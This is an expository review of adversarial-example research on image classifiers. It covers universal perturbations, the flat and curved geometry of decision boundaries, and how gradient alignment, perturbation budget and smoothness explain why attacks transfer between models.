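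Each perturbation was built from 10,000 images and tested on 50,000 others. With pixel values from 0 to 255, its size was limited either to an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, or to a change of at most 10 in any pixel value (the ℓ∞ limit). The ℓ2 perturbations changed the labels of 82.0% to 90.3% of the new images, depending on the network, and the ℓ∞ perturbations changed 77.8% to 93.7%. These rates were all within 2.5 percentage points of the rates on the images used to build the perturbations. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels.

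Random perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changed only 10% of labels on CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, compared with about 85% for the universal perturbation. An adversarial perturbation made for one randomly chosen image and scaled to a similar length also did much worse than the universal one. Goodfellow and colleagues' claim holds in a weaker form for these networks. Some directions work on most images, but an attacker has to search for them, and the best direction for one image is usually not among them.

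Universal perturbations are also much longer than a single image requires. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most individual images. By the √d rule for flat boundaries, the boundary is then about 50 from a typical image, so a universal perturbation, with a length of about 2,000, is about 40 times as long as the shortest one. At that length, it can cross a flat boundary at an angle of up to 88.6° to the shortest path, so it needs to tilt only slightly toward each image's boundary.

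### How the boundaries line up

A single direction can be tilted toward thousands of boundaries only if the directions those boundaries face are related. To measure this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Each of these perturbations meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal, which is the direction the boundary faces at that point.

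They scaled the normals to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and calculated its singular values. Each value measures how much of the normals' combined length lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures the most. Only the first value would be above zero if all the images shared one flat boundary, and the values would fall slowly if the normals pointed in random directions. For CaffeNet they fell quickly, so much of the normals' combined length lies along a small share of the available directions.

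The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the leading 100 directions and added it to images they had not used in the calculation. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, almost four times as many as a fully random vector of the same length.

A flat boundary would produce about this rate. If its normal lies entirely within the 100 directions, a random vector from their span moves the image toward or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of 2,000/√100 = 200, so it moves the image at least 50 toward the boundary about 40% of the time. A fully random vector has a standard deviation of only about 5 along the normal, so the 10% of labels it changed presumably belong to images unusually close to a boundary. This check is rough because the distances vary and the normals do not lie entirely within the 100 directions.

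The number of labels may help explain the optimised perturbation's 85% rate. With two equally common labels and one flat boundary, a fixed perturbation can fool the model on at most half of the images, because it pushes the other half deeper into their correct region. With 1,000 labels, a perturbation can raise one label's score above the others, which moves images of the other 999 classes across flat boundaries. Similarly, the universal perturbation for GoogLeNet sent most images to a few "dominant labels", although the algorithm did not target any particular label.

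### Flat or curved boundaries?

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out what each kind of boundary would allow. They first assumed that the boundaries are locally flat and at distance 1 from every image, with normals close to an m-dimensional subspace. They proved that some perturbation of length proportional to √m then changes the label of most images, if an attacker may either add or subtract it. As in the rough check, this is because a random vector from the subspace typically has 1/√m of its length along any one normal.

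A linear classifier with L labels has normals that span at most L − 1 dimensions, so a fairly short universal perturbation exists. In deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of labels, and the guaranteed length becomes too large to explain why the observed universal perturbations are so short.

Curvature can make a perturbation succeed even if it has no component toward the nearest point of the boundary. Suppose that, in one plane through an image, the boundary is a circle of radius 13 with the image inside it, 1 unit from the edge. A step at a right angle to the shortest path to the edge crosses the circle after 5 units, and so does a step in the opposite direction. Neither step would cross a flat boundary, no matter how long it was.

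Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that a boundary which bends around the image in this way has positive curvature. Suppose that it does so for almost all images, with curvature of at least κ along most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of roughly

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

The first term also includes a factor that depends on the share of images to be fooled. This result does not require the normals to line up. It also gives a perturbation that has the same sign for all the images it fools, whereas the flat-boundary theorem's perturbation must be reversed for some images.

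To look for such a subspace, they measured the curvature of the decision boundary at points near 100 CIFAR-10 training images for LeNet, a small convolutional network. They averaged these measurements and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. Random vectors from the span of these directions changed the network's labels on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to change most labels. The earlier algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the leading normals changed fewer labels.

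The researchers also drew cross-sections of the decision boundaries of CaffeNet and LeNet. The boundaries bent strongly around the images along universal perturbations from the earlier algorithm, which does not measure curvature, but were almost flat along random directions.

The evidence therefore fits a boundary that is nearly flat in most directions and bends around images in a few directions that many images share. This is compatible with the flat-boundary results for random subspaces, because random subspaces mostly miss those few directions. It also counts against the pocket description, since a boundary that bends around the correctly classified image leaves more room for errors than a flat one would.

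The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so the term "curvature" needs some care here. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) point out in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that these studies compare gradients a small distance apart, which in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary.

### Class scores along a fixed direction

Jetley and colleagues also found that certain directions are associated with specific classes. For each class, they took images that a network had assigned to other classes, used DeepFool to move them to the boundary of that class, and averaged the curvature there. They then moved test images along the resulting directions and recorded the class scores.

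Along one direction for a CIFAR-10 network, almost any image eventually became a "frog". A deer with a faint pattern of diamond stripes was enough. The curve of the frog score had nearly the same shape for most images and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues describe this with the approximation

F(x) ≈ G(a) + H(b)

where F is the class score, a is the image's component along the direction, and b is everything else in the image. If this held exactly, a given change in a would shift the score by an amount that depends only on the starting value of a, whatever the rest of the image shows. This is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues meant by direction mattering more than location, but it does not require a linear score.

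The score is nonlinear. Adding the striped pattern and subtracting it both made the network more likely to answer "frog", with roughly symmetrical curves, whereas a linear score would rise in one direction and fall in the other. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to respond this way because contrast can reverse in natural images. For example, a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. They note that networks trained on MNIST may be an exception, since its digits are always the same shade against the same background.

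Directions with strong negative curvature moved images out of the class, while flat directions barely changed any score over a wide range. The link between directions and classes also explains the dominant labels, because a universal perturbation along a class's direction pushes all kinds of images toward that class.

### The directions that carry accuracy

Jetley and colleagues next asked whether networks use these directions to classify ordinary images. They kept only each image's components along a chosen set of directions and measured the network's accuracy. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the classification. The flattest directions were much less useful.

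They then measured how much of the length of DeepFool, FGSM and universal perturbations lay in each of these sets of directions. Sets that contributed more to accuracy held a larger share of that length. When they confined DeepFool to one set at a time, its perturbations were shortest in the sets whose image components people could also recognise.

A defence that discards these directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.1%. DeepFool perturbations made for the original network changed only 41.65% of labels instead of all of them. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised the rate to 88.3%, though they were still only about 1.5% of the length of the images. As in the noise tests, much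 of the apparent protection arose because DeepFool stops just past the boundary.

The result also bears on Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks toward the data. Accuracy along the most vulnerable directions was nearly the same on training and test images, and the gap appeared along less vulnerable ones. At least in these networks, the main adversarial directions carry patterns that help classify new images, even if people would not use them. The experiments do not show that every accurate classifier must rely on the same directions, since they only remove directions from trained networks.

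### Directions learned from a whole dataset

Perturbations made separately for different images also share a structure. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) labels each perturbation with the label of the image it targets. A linear classifier can then separate the perturbations almost perfectly, and one trained on perturbations for training images also works well on those for test images if the same procedure generated both. The separation is less complete outside the settings the theory covers, but a linear classifier still does much better on the perturbations than on the original images.

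Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, use a greedy algorithm to learn a set of adversarial directions from a whole dataset. They write each image's perturbation as a weighted sum of these directions, followed by a nonlinear projection. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they find that the perturbations occupy a space embedded within the full input space.

This is a looser kind of sharing than a universal perturbation requires, because each image can combine the common directions in its own way instead of using the same combination as every other image. It therefore allows for the fact that the best attack differs between images.

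### Many inputs, one model

Directions that work across images are stronger evidence against isolated pockets than a large adversarial region around one image, because that image might lie next to an unusually large pocket. A universal perturbation moves every image by the same amount in the same direction. Applying one to 50,000 photographs changes CaffeNet's label for about 85% of them, while random noise of the same length changes 10%. If the pockets were scattered independently around each image, the universal perturbation would change about as many labels as the noise. Isolated pockets could explain the difference only if they lay at the same offset from most images, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

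Jetley and colleagues' score curves also show that the effect typically keeps growing over a wide range as the step gets longer, so the errors do not occur only at one precise offset. None of this proves that the misclassified regions near different images are connected.

A direction that works on many images may also still fail on another model. Suppose that images in one class are all black and images in the other are all white. One linear model uses only the left half of each image, and a second uses only the right half. Both classify every image correctly, and each has a direction that works on every image. But turning the left half of an image from black to white fools the first model without changing the second model's scores.

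Real networks fall between this case and complete agreement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their universal perturbations, which change no pixel by more than 10, on the other five networks. The table gives the share of labels that changed.

| Perturbation made for | On the same network | On the other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
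| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Every perturbation worked less well on other networks than on its own. The drop was smallest between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have very similar designs. ResNet-152's perturbation was among the better ones on its own network, but it changed at most about half of the labels on any other. So a direction's success across images doesn't reliably predict its success across models.

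The curved directions overlap between networks too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the subspaces for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network, had several directions nearly in common. The boundary of VGG-16 also bent around most of the images they plotted along a direction calculated for CaffeNet.

Liu and Canu describe the space they learned from one model as "model-agnostic". They also report that the space for an ordinarily trained model is a subset of the space for a robust one, and they take this as a sign that adversarial examples come from the distribution of the data. But models trained on the same dataset can share directions because of the data or because of similar training methods, and comparing such models cannot fully separate these two causes.

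## Why would broad regions make adversarial examples transfer?

Universal perturbations lose some of their effect on a second network but keep much of it, and an explanation of transfer has to account for both facts. Goodfellow and colleagues combined two claims to explain transfer. They argued that if misclassified inputs fill broad regions, an input that fools one classifier has "a fairly high prior probability" of fooling another. They also argued that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, so the networks tend to give an altered image the same wrong label.

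If adversarial examples occurred only at very precise locations, like the rational numbers among the reals, two separately trained models could share them only by coincidence. Broad regions remove the need for precision, but two models' regions could still lie in different places. In their closing summary, Goodfellow and colleagues rely more on similarity, attributing transfer to perturbations that line up with a model's weights and to "different models learning similar functions".

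They expected this similarity because a linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the same data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s. Because the two models' weights look alike, their adversarial examples do too. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

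### Agreement on the wrong label

To test the similarity claim, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network. They then gave the examples that fooled it to a linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear, shallow RBF network.

| Model tested | Gave the maxout network's wrong label | Gave that label when it also made an error | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% | about 65% |
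| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% | about 29% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. This gives the share of examples that the model misclassified, because a model that repeats the maxout network's wrong label has also made an error.

If all nine wrong labels were equally likely, two models that both erred would agree 11% of the time by chance. The real baseline is higher because some digits look alike, and almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. When the RBF network and the softmax classifier both erred, they agreed 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model. But resemblances between digits could produce the same figure, in which case only the difference between about 54% and 84.6% is evidence that the maxout network is especially close to a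 linear classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the linear account fits a large share of the maxout network's errors. They acknowledged that it leaves others unexplained, including some that transfer. The implied error rates support this caution. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 fools a softmax classifier on 99.9% of images when it uses that classifier's own gradient, but only about two-thirds of the examples made for the maxout network fooled the same classifier.

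*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also tests whether adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out when several networks vote. The experiment used twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. The combined classifier misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples made for all twelve networks together and 87.9% of those made for just one. If the attack had exploited a quirk of that one network, the other eleven would have outvoted it. However, the networks shared a design and a training set, so this is one of the easiest cases for transfer. The result also doesn't show whether the networks had broad adversarial regions, similar ones or both.

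### How many directions two models share

Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap directly on MNIST. They took the perpendicular adversarial directions that GAAS found on a source model and tested each on a target model, using an ℓ2 budget of 5. They also tested random perturbations of the same length from the space that the directions span.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
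|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the source, on average | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points from the span that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points from the span that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |
| Transfer rate of a single gradient step | 95% | 68% |

On average, 56% of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks but only 15% between the convolutional ones. Of 42 directions, 22 transferred between the malware detectors trained on Android apps.

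Random points from the span fooled the targets much more often than the individual directions did. Flat boundaries could explain this if the random mixtures used only positive weights. When the gradient is an equal mix of 44 perpendicular directions, each direction is about 81° from it, so a step along one makes little progress toward the boundary. A mixture with random positive weights is typically only about 37° from the gradient, so a step of the same length goes much further past the source's boundary and is more likely to cross the target's.

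### Stepping past the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues then measured the gap between two models' boundaries. Starting from a test digit, they moved along a straight line in steps of 0.05, recorded the distance at which each model's label changed, and took the difference. They did this along lines toward an adversarial example, toward the nearest test digit of another class, and toward a random point that the model labelled differently.

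For a pair of fully connected networks, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. A step of 1.96 would cross both boundaries in an average case, and the budget of 5 allows a step more than twice as long. Such overshooting also explains why lengthening Szegedy and colleagues' minimal changes sharply raised the error rates on their other networks.

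*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. A maximum-confidence attack uses all of the allowed change to push the image as far as possible into the wrong class. Maximum-confidence examples tend to transfer better because they can still fool a target model whose boundary is in a slightly different place.

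The gap also gives a rough estimate of how similar the two networks' gradients were. If both boundaries are flat and equally close to the image, a line that meets one at a right angle at a distance of 1.64 reaches the other at 1.64/ρ, where ρ is the gradient alignment. Setting this equal to 1.96 gives ρ ≈ 0.84, or an angle of about 33°. The true value could be quite different, because the published distances are averages and the gap also includes cases where the target's boundary is nearer.

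For most combinations of logistic regression, SVM and neural network, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance to the source's boundary in all three kinds of direction. Accuracy alone explains some of this closeness. On a line between two digits of different classes, two accurate models must both change their label somewhere before the second digit, but accuracy doesn't require this in an adversarial direction. When the SVM was the source, the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to its use of a separate classifier for each digit.

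A budget of 5 is also large for MNIST. Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that were 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance, even after leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. A perturbation of length 5 can therefore be longer than the distance between two real digits of different classes. An attack that can move an input that far may transfer even if the two models' gradients agree only loosely.

### Are larger subspaces more likely to meet?

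Tramèr and colleagues argue that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, and that this makes transfer possible. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) repeats the argument and lists overlapping subspaces as one of several reasons for transfer, alongside dense adversarial regions and models that learn similar things. But two models' subspaces can each have many dimensions without overlapping, so the overlap still needs to be explained.

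Two unrelated subspaces (flat spaces through the origin), with j and k dimensions, normally meet only at the origin unless j + k is larger than the number of dimensions in the surrounding space. In three dimensions, two different lines through the origin share only that point, while two different planes through it share a line. Two unrelated 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional MNIST space should share only the origin, because their dimensions add up to just 88. Even the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, would typically be more than 60° apart. Two subspaces of equal size would be certain to share more than the origin only if each had more than 392 dimensions.

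Individual directions would not transfer between unrelated models either. If the target's boundary is flat and at distance 1, a step of length 5 in an unrelated direction changes the image's distance from it with a standard deviation of only 5/28 ≈ 0.18. Crossing the boundary would take a shift of 5.6 standard deviations, so we would expect none of the 44 directions to fool the target. The 24.87 that did are evidence that the two networks had learned similar boundaries.

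The adversarial regions themselves have all 784 dimensions and can easily overlap, but they fill too little of the space within the budget for the argument to work for them. With a flat boundary at distance 1 and a budget of 5, a random point within the budget has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being on the wrong side. A region of that size cannot give an unrelated attack a "fairly high" chance of success.

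Tramèr and colleagues also found independent adversarial directions that support a broad, connected region but rarely transfer. Their convex optimisation method stays within a single linear piece of the source network, so every weighted average of the perturbations it finds also fools that network. Yet these perturbations had a transfer rate of only 17%, compared with 95% for a gradient step, and for 70% of images none of them fooled the target network. Part of the difference may arise because the method accepts perturbations that barely cross the source network's boundary, while a gradient step can overshoot it.

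### Two flat boundaries

A simple model separates the effect of breadth from the effect of similarity. Suppose the source and target models both have flat boundaries at distance m from an image. Let u and v be the unit vectors along their input gradients, and let ρ = u·v be the cosine of the angle between them. A perturbation r crosses the source's boundary when r·u > m and the target's when r·v > m, so it fools both models if both inequalities hold.

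To find the smallest budget that allows this, add the two conditions together:

r·(u + v) ≥ 2m

The vector u + v has length √(2 + 2ρ), so r must have a length of at least 2m/√(2 + 2ρ), which simplifies to

ε ≥ m√(2/(1 + ρ))

The shortest such perturbation points along u + v, halfway between the two gradients. An attacker who has only the source model does not know v and steps along u instead. A step of length ε in that direction moves the image a distance ερ toward the target's boundary, so it fools the target only if

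ρ ≥ m/ε

The table gives the budgets required by these two conditions when m = 1.

| Gradient alignment ρ | Budget at which some perturbation fools both | Budget at which a gradient step on the source fools the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1.38 | 20 |
| 0 | 1.41 | never |
| −0.5 | 2 | never |

With a budget of 5, the required alignment is 0.2, so the two gradients can be as much as 78° apart. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), another survey, claims that an example far enough outside the correct class's region "would most certainly transfer". For flat boundaries, this holds when ρ is positive and the budget is large enough, but no distance is enough when ρ is zero or negative.

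Breadth lowers the similarity that transfer requires, but the models must still be somewhat similar. By the GAAS count for a flat boundary, a model has k = (ε/m)² perpendicular adversarial directions, before rounding, so the condition requires an alignment of 1/√k. That is 0.2 for a model with 25 adversarial directions and 0.1 for one with 100.

Unrelated models almost never reach these values. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, studied two networks whose final layers are linear and whose internal representations differ by a random rotation. If an attacker makes the best perturbation for one network's representation and applies it to the other's, the ratio of the effects is the cosine between two random directions. The same formula applies to two linear classifiers with unrelated weights. In H dimensions, the cosine has an average of zero and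 a variance of 1/H, and the probability that it is at least t in absolute value is no more than

2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For 784 dimensions and t = 0.2, this is about 3 in 10 million. A typical cosine is around 1/28, or 0.036, so a gradient step would need a budget 28 times the distance to the boundary. At that budget, all 784 directions are adversarial for each model. Even then, the cosine would be negative half the time, and those steps would move the image away from the target's boundary.

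The difference between the two budget columns also shows that adversarial regions can overlap without making the attack transfer. Once the budget exceeds 1.41, even models with perpendicular gradients share adversarial examples, but an attacker who follows the source model's gradient never reaches them.

Even when the source's and target's adversarial regions overlap, most points in the source's region can fail to transfer. Suppose ρ is 0.8, m is 1 and the budget is 5. A full gradient step on the source then always fools the target. But a point drawn at random from the source's adversarial region fools the target only about 5% of the time, because nearly all of the region's volume lies just past the source's boundary. High transfer rates therefore depend on how attackers choose their examples as well as on the regions.

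### Why transfer can work in only one direction

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues against explaining transfer by the similarity of two models' boundaries, because similarity is symmetric and transfer often isn't. Examples made for model A may fool model B much more often than examples made for B fool A. The paper concludes that whether a particular example transfers depends only on where the target's boundary lies relative to the original and altered inputs.

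*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that adversarial examples made for VGG-16 were highly transferable to Inception-v2, but those made for Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. The study calculated transfer rates over all the examples it made, including those that failed to fool the model they were made for, so some of the difference may reflect weaker attacks on Inception-v2.

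Transfer can also be asymmetric when the boundaries are flat, even though the angle between two gradients is the same in both directions. If the boundaries are at different distances, the condition for transfer becomes ρ ≥ m_t/ε, where m_t is the distance to the target's boundary. Suppose model A's boundary is at distance 1, model B's is at distance 2, ρ is 0.3 and the budget ε is 5. A step along either model's gradient then moves the image 1.5 toward the other model's boundary, which is enough to fool A but not B.

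Demontis and colleagues reach a similar result by treating the loss as linear over the perturbation. In their analysis, a transferred attack's success depends on how well the source and target gradients align and on the size of the target's gradient. For a given margin between the correct label and its rival, a larger gradient means a closer boundary, so this second factor corresponds to m_t. They add a third factor, how much the source's loss surface varies, because an attack on an irregular surface can end at a peak that exists only in the source.

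### When the boundaries are curved

Some theorems about transfer do not need flat boundaries. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images from random vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers. Moving such a vector by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, and that neither gives any one label to much more than half of them. The probability that some perturbation of length η changes both classifiers' labels is then at least

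1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ

If the classifiers disagree on 1% of images, a shared perturbation of length 3L exists for at least 96% of images. This length is small compared with that of an image if the random vectors have many dimensions and L is modest. The theorem requires no similarity between the classifiers beyond agreement on ordinary images. But like the middle column of the table, it shows only that a shared perturbation exists, not how to find one using a single model, so it supports the breadth claim less strongly than it appears to.

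Theorems about attacks that do use a single model bring gradient alignment back in. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower limit on the probability of transfer that has the form

C − b√(1 − S)

S measures the similarity of the two models' loss gradients. C and b depend partly on smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradients change as the input changes. In less smooth models, C is smaller and b is larger, so the guarantee is weaker. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives another lower limit from the same two properties.

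Smoothness is the link to breadth. If the gradient hardly changes over the length of a perturbation, the boundary is close to flat on that scale, so the argument about two flat boundaries holds approximately. If the gradient changes quickly, two models with well-aligned gradients at the original image may still have very different boundaries a short distance away.

### Changing how similar the models are

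The most direct test of the breadth claim is to vary how similar models are while keeping their boundaries flat. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) does this with small linear networks. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has fewer hidden units than classes (two units for seven classes, in one example), so it cannot give every class its own perpendicular direction. Evidence for one class therefore affects the scores of others, and an attacker can exploit this interference.

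The researchers varied how similar the networks were by changing the correlations in their training data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the class directions differently, and attacks made on one network fooled another 5% of the time. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes appeared together, the arrangements were more alike and the transfer rate was 33%. When correlations linked all of the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and the rate was 98%.

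The boundary between any two classes is flat in all of these networks, so linearity alone would predict broad regions in all three cases, but not a rise from 5% to 98%. But changing the correlations also changes the inputs and may have moved the boundaries closer to them, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of similarity. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the arrangement of the class directions determines which perturbations succeed. When they trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the patterns of interference between classes had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, which suggests that ordinary image data can also push networks toward similar arrangements.

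*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained an attack on one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and tested it on four others that differed only in their training settings, and on four vision transformers. The attack lowered the other ResNets' accuracy by 39 to 56 percentage points and reproduced 82% to 91% of the errors it had caused on the source. It was much less effective on the transformers. The source model was the same each time, so the breadth of its adversarial regions cannot explain the difference. The transformers' gradients may have pointed in different directions, or their decision boundaries may have been farther from the images, and either would reduce transfer.

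## What predicts transfer in larger and newer models?

If boundaries are flat, an attack transfers when the budget is large enough and the two models' gradients point at least roughly the same way. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured gradient alignment on five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16). Two networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.01 to 0.04, but adversarial examples still transferred.

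The researchers used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. An untargeted attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label, while a targeted attack had to produce a chosen label far in meaning from the correct one. The table gives the root-mean-square size of each change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change to the image | Size | Result on networks not used to make it |
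|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24 | 67–86% still classified correctly |
| Untargeted, small | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% still classified correctly |
| Untargeted, large | 23 | 5–39% still classified correctly |
| Untargeted, made on four networks at once | 17 | 0–6% still classified correctly |
| Targeted | 23 | 0–4% given the chosen label |
| Targeted, made on four networks at once | 30 | 11–46% given the chosen label |

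The large untargeted examples in the third row came from an attack that takes 100 steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. A single step of about the same size along the source's gradient worked just as well, and the other networks classified only 7% to 25% of the resulting images correctly. A step almost perpendicular to a network's own gradient was therefore enough to fool it on most images.

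### Why nearly perpendicular gradients can be enough

The measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 are small but well above chance. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 pixel values, and the cosine between two unrelated directions in a space of that size is typically about 0.0026 in magnitude. It is as often negative as positive, so its average over 100 images would be almost zero.

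The attacks were also very large. A root-mean-square change of 23 is an ℓ2 length of about 8,900. If the target's boundary is flat and about 50 away, as the noise results for CaffeNet suggested, a cosine of only 50/8,900 ≈ 0.006 is enough to reach it. All the measured averages exceed that. A step of 8,900 at a cosine of 0.02 moves the image about 180 toward the boundary, more than three times as far as necessary. The small examples in the table have lengths of roughly 500, so the same cosine would move them only about 10, which fits their poor transfer.

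The estimate depends heavily on the distance to the boundary, which comes from a different network. If the boundary were 500 away, the required cosine would be about 0.06, and none of the averages would reach it. The small examples show only that the boundary is no farther than that.

The boundary is probably not flat over such a long step in any case. Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded where ResNet-152 misclassified it. The errors formed four separate intervals along the line. For a photograph of an anemone fish, they also mapped the predicted labels on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. Moving against the gradient led to a wrong label much sooner than moving in the random direction did, although it should have made the correct label more secure. A boundary that bends around the image, as in the studies of universal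 perturbations, would produce this result and also let a nearly perpendicular step succeed.

In the same plane, the boundaries of all five networks nearly coincided. This is compatible with the cosines, because the cosine compares the networks' responses to an infinitesimal change at the original image, while the map compares where their labels change many units away. The map also covers only one photograph and two directions out of 150,528.

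VGG-16's map had a small hole of misclassified points inside the correctly classified area, which is close to a literal pocket. None of the other four networks had a hole there. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may partly explain why very small adversarial changes exist but transfer poorly. The hole might connect to other errors through dimensions outside the plane, but an example inside it would still fool only VGG-16.

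### Attacking several networks at once

Near the original image of an anemone fish, moving along VGG-16's gradient first changed the label to "orange" in all three ResNets. Farther out, even the ResNets disagreed with one another. Each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels within the mapped plane, so a targeted attack confined to that plane could not reach most target labels.

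The networks still gave the same wrong label more often than expected by chance. When two networks both misclassified an untargeted example made for VGG-16, their labels matched in 13% to 40% of cases. Some of this agreement comes from common mistakes, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which made up 7% to 15% of the predictions. But if the networks' mistakes were independent and occurred at those rates, the labels would match only about 2% of the time.

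Both kinds of attack transferred much better to the fifth network when they were computed against the other four together. In the earlier calculation with two flat boundaries, perturbations that fool both models can exist even when following one model's gradient never finds them. An attack on several models searches for such perturbations directly.

Averaging gradients also strengthens whatever the networks share. If the gradients of k networks all have the same length and the same cosine ρ with one another and with the target's gradient, their average has a cosine with the target's gradient of

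ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.02, using four networks raises the alignment to about 0.04, which halves the budget a single step needs. But a single step computed on four networks still left 19% to 23% of images correctly classified by the fifth, compared with at most 6% for the 100-step attack of the same size. Most of that difference must come from how the gradients change over the 100 steps. Extra steps brought no such gain when the attack used only one network, perhaps because they followed peculiarities of that network's loss.

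Liu and colleagues also submitted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose model and training data they did not know. Targeted examples caused misclassification much more often than they produced the intended label. By the researchers' own subjective judgment, 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 received irrelevant labels, but only 2% received labels close to the intended one. For examples made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%.

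### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues give a formula that explains how a small alignment can still matter. If the target's loss is linear over the perturbation, an ℓ2 attack of length ε along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by

Δloss ≈ ε · S · R

S is the length of the target's input gradient, and R is the gradient alignment. An attacker with full access to the target would do ε · S damage, so R is the fraction of that damage a transferred attack does. At a cosine of 0.02, the transferred attack has 2% of the effect of a direct attack of the same size. This may be enough to succeed if the perturbation budget is more than 50 times what a direct attack needs.

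Demontis and colleagues measure their third factor, the variability of the source's loss, by its variance V at a given input when they retrain the source on different samples of the data:

V = E[loss²] − (E[loss])²

If V is large, the source's loss is likely to have peaks that other models lack, and these resemble pockets.

They tested the three quantities on MNIST 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for the source and target. The models included linear classifiers, SVMs with curved boundaries, small neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained a weakly regularised and a strongly regularised version of each type, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits.

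Strongly regularised target models had smaller gradients and were harder to fool, while strongly regularised source models had less variable losses and produced examples that transferred better. This held even when the source had only a fifth as much training data as the target. The alignment between source and target gradients correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error rate under a transferred attack to its error rate under a direct one. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors.

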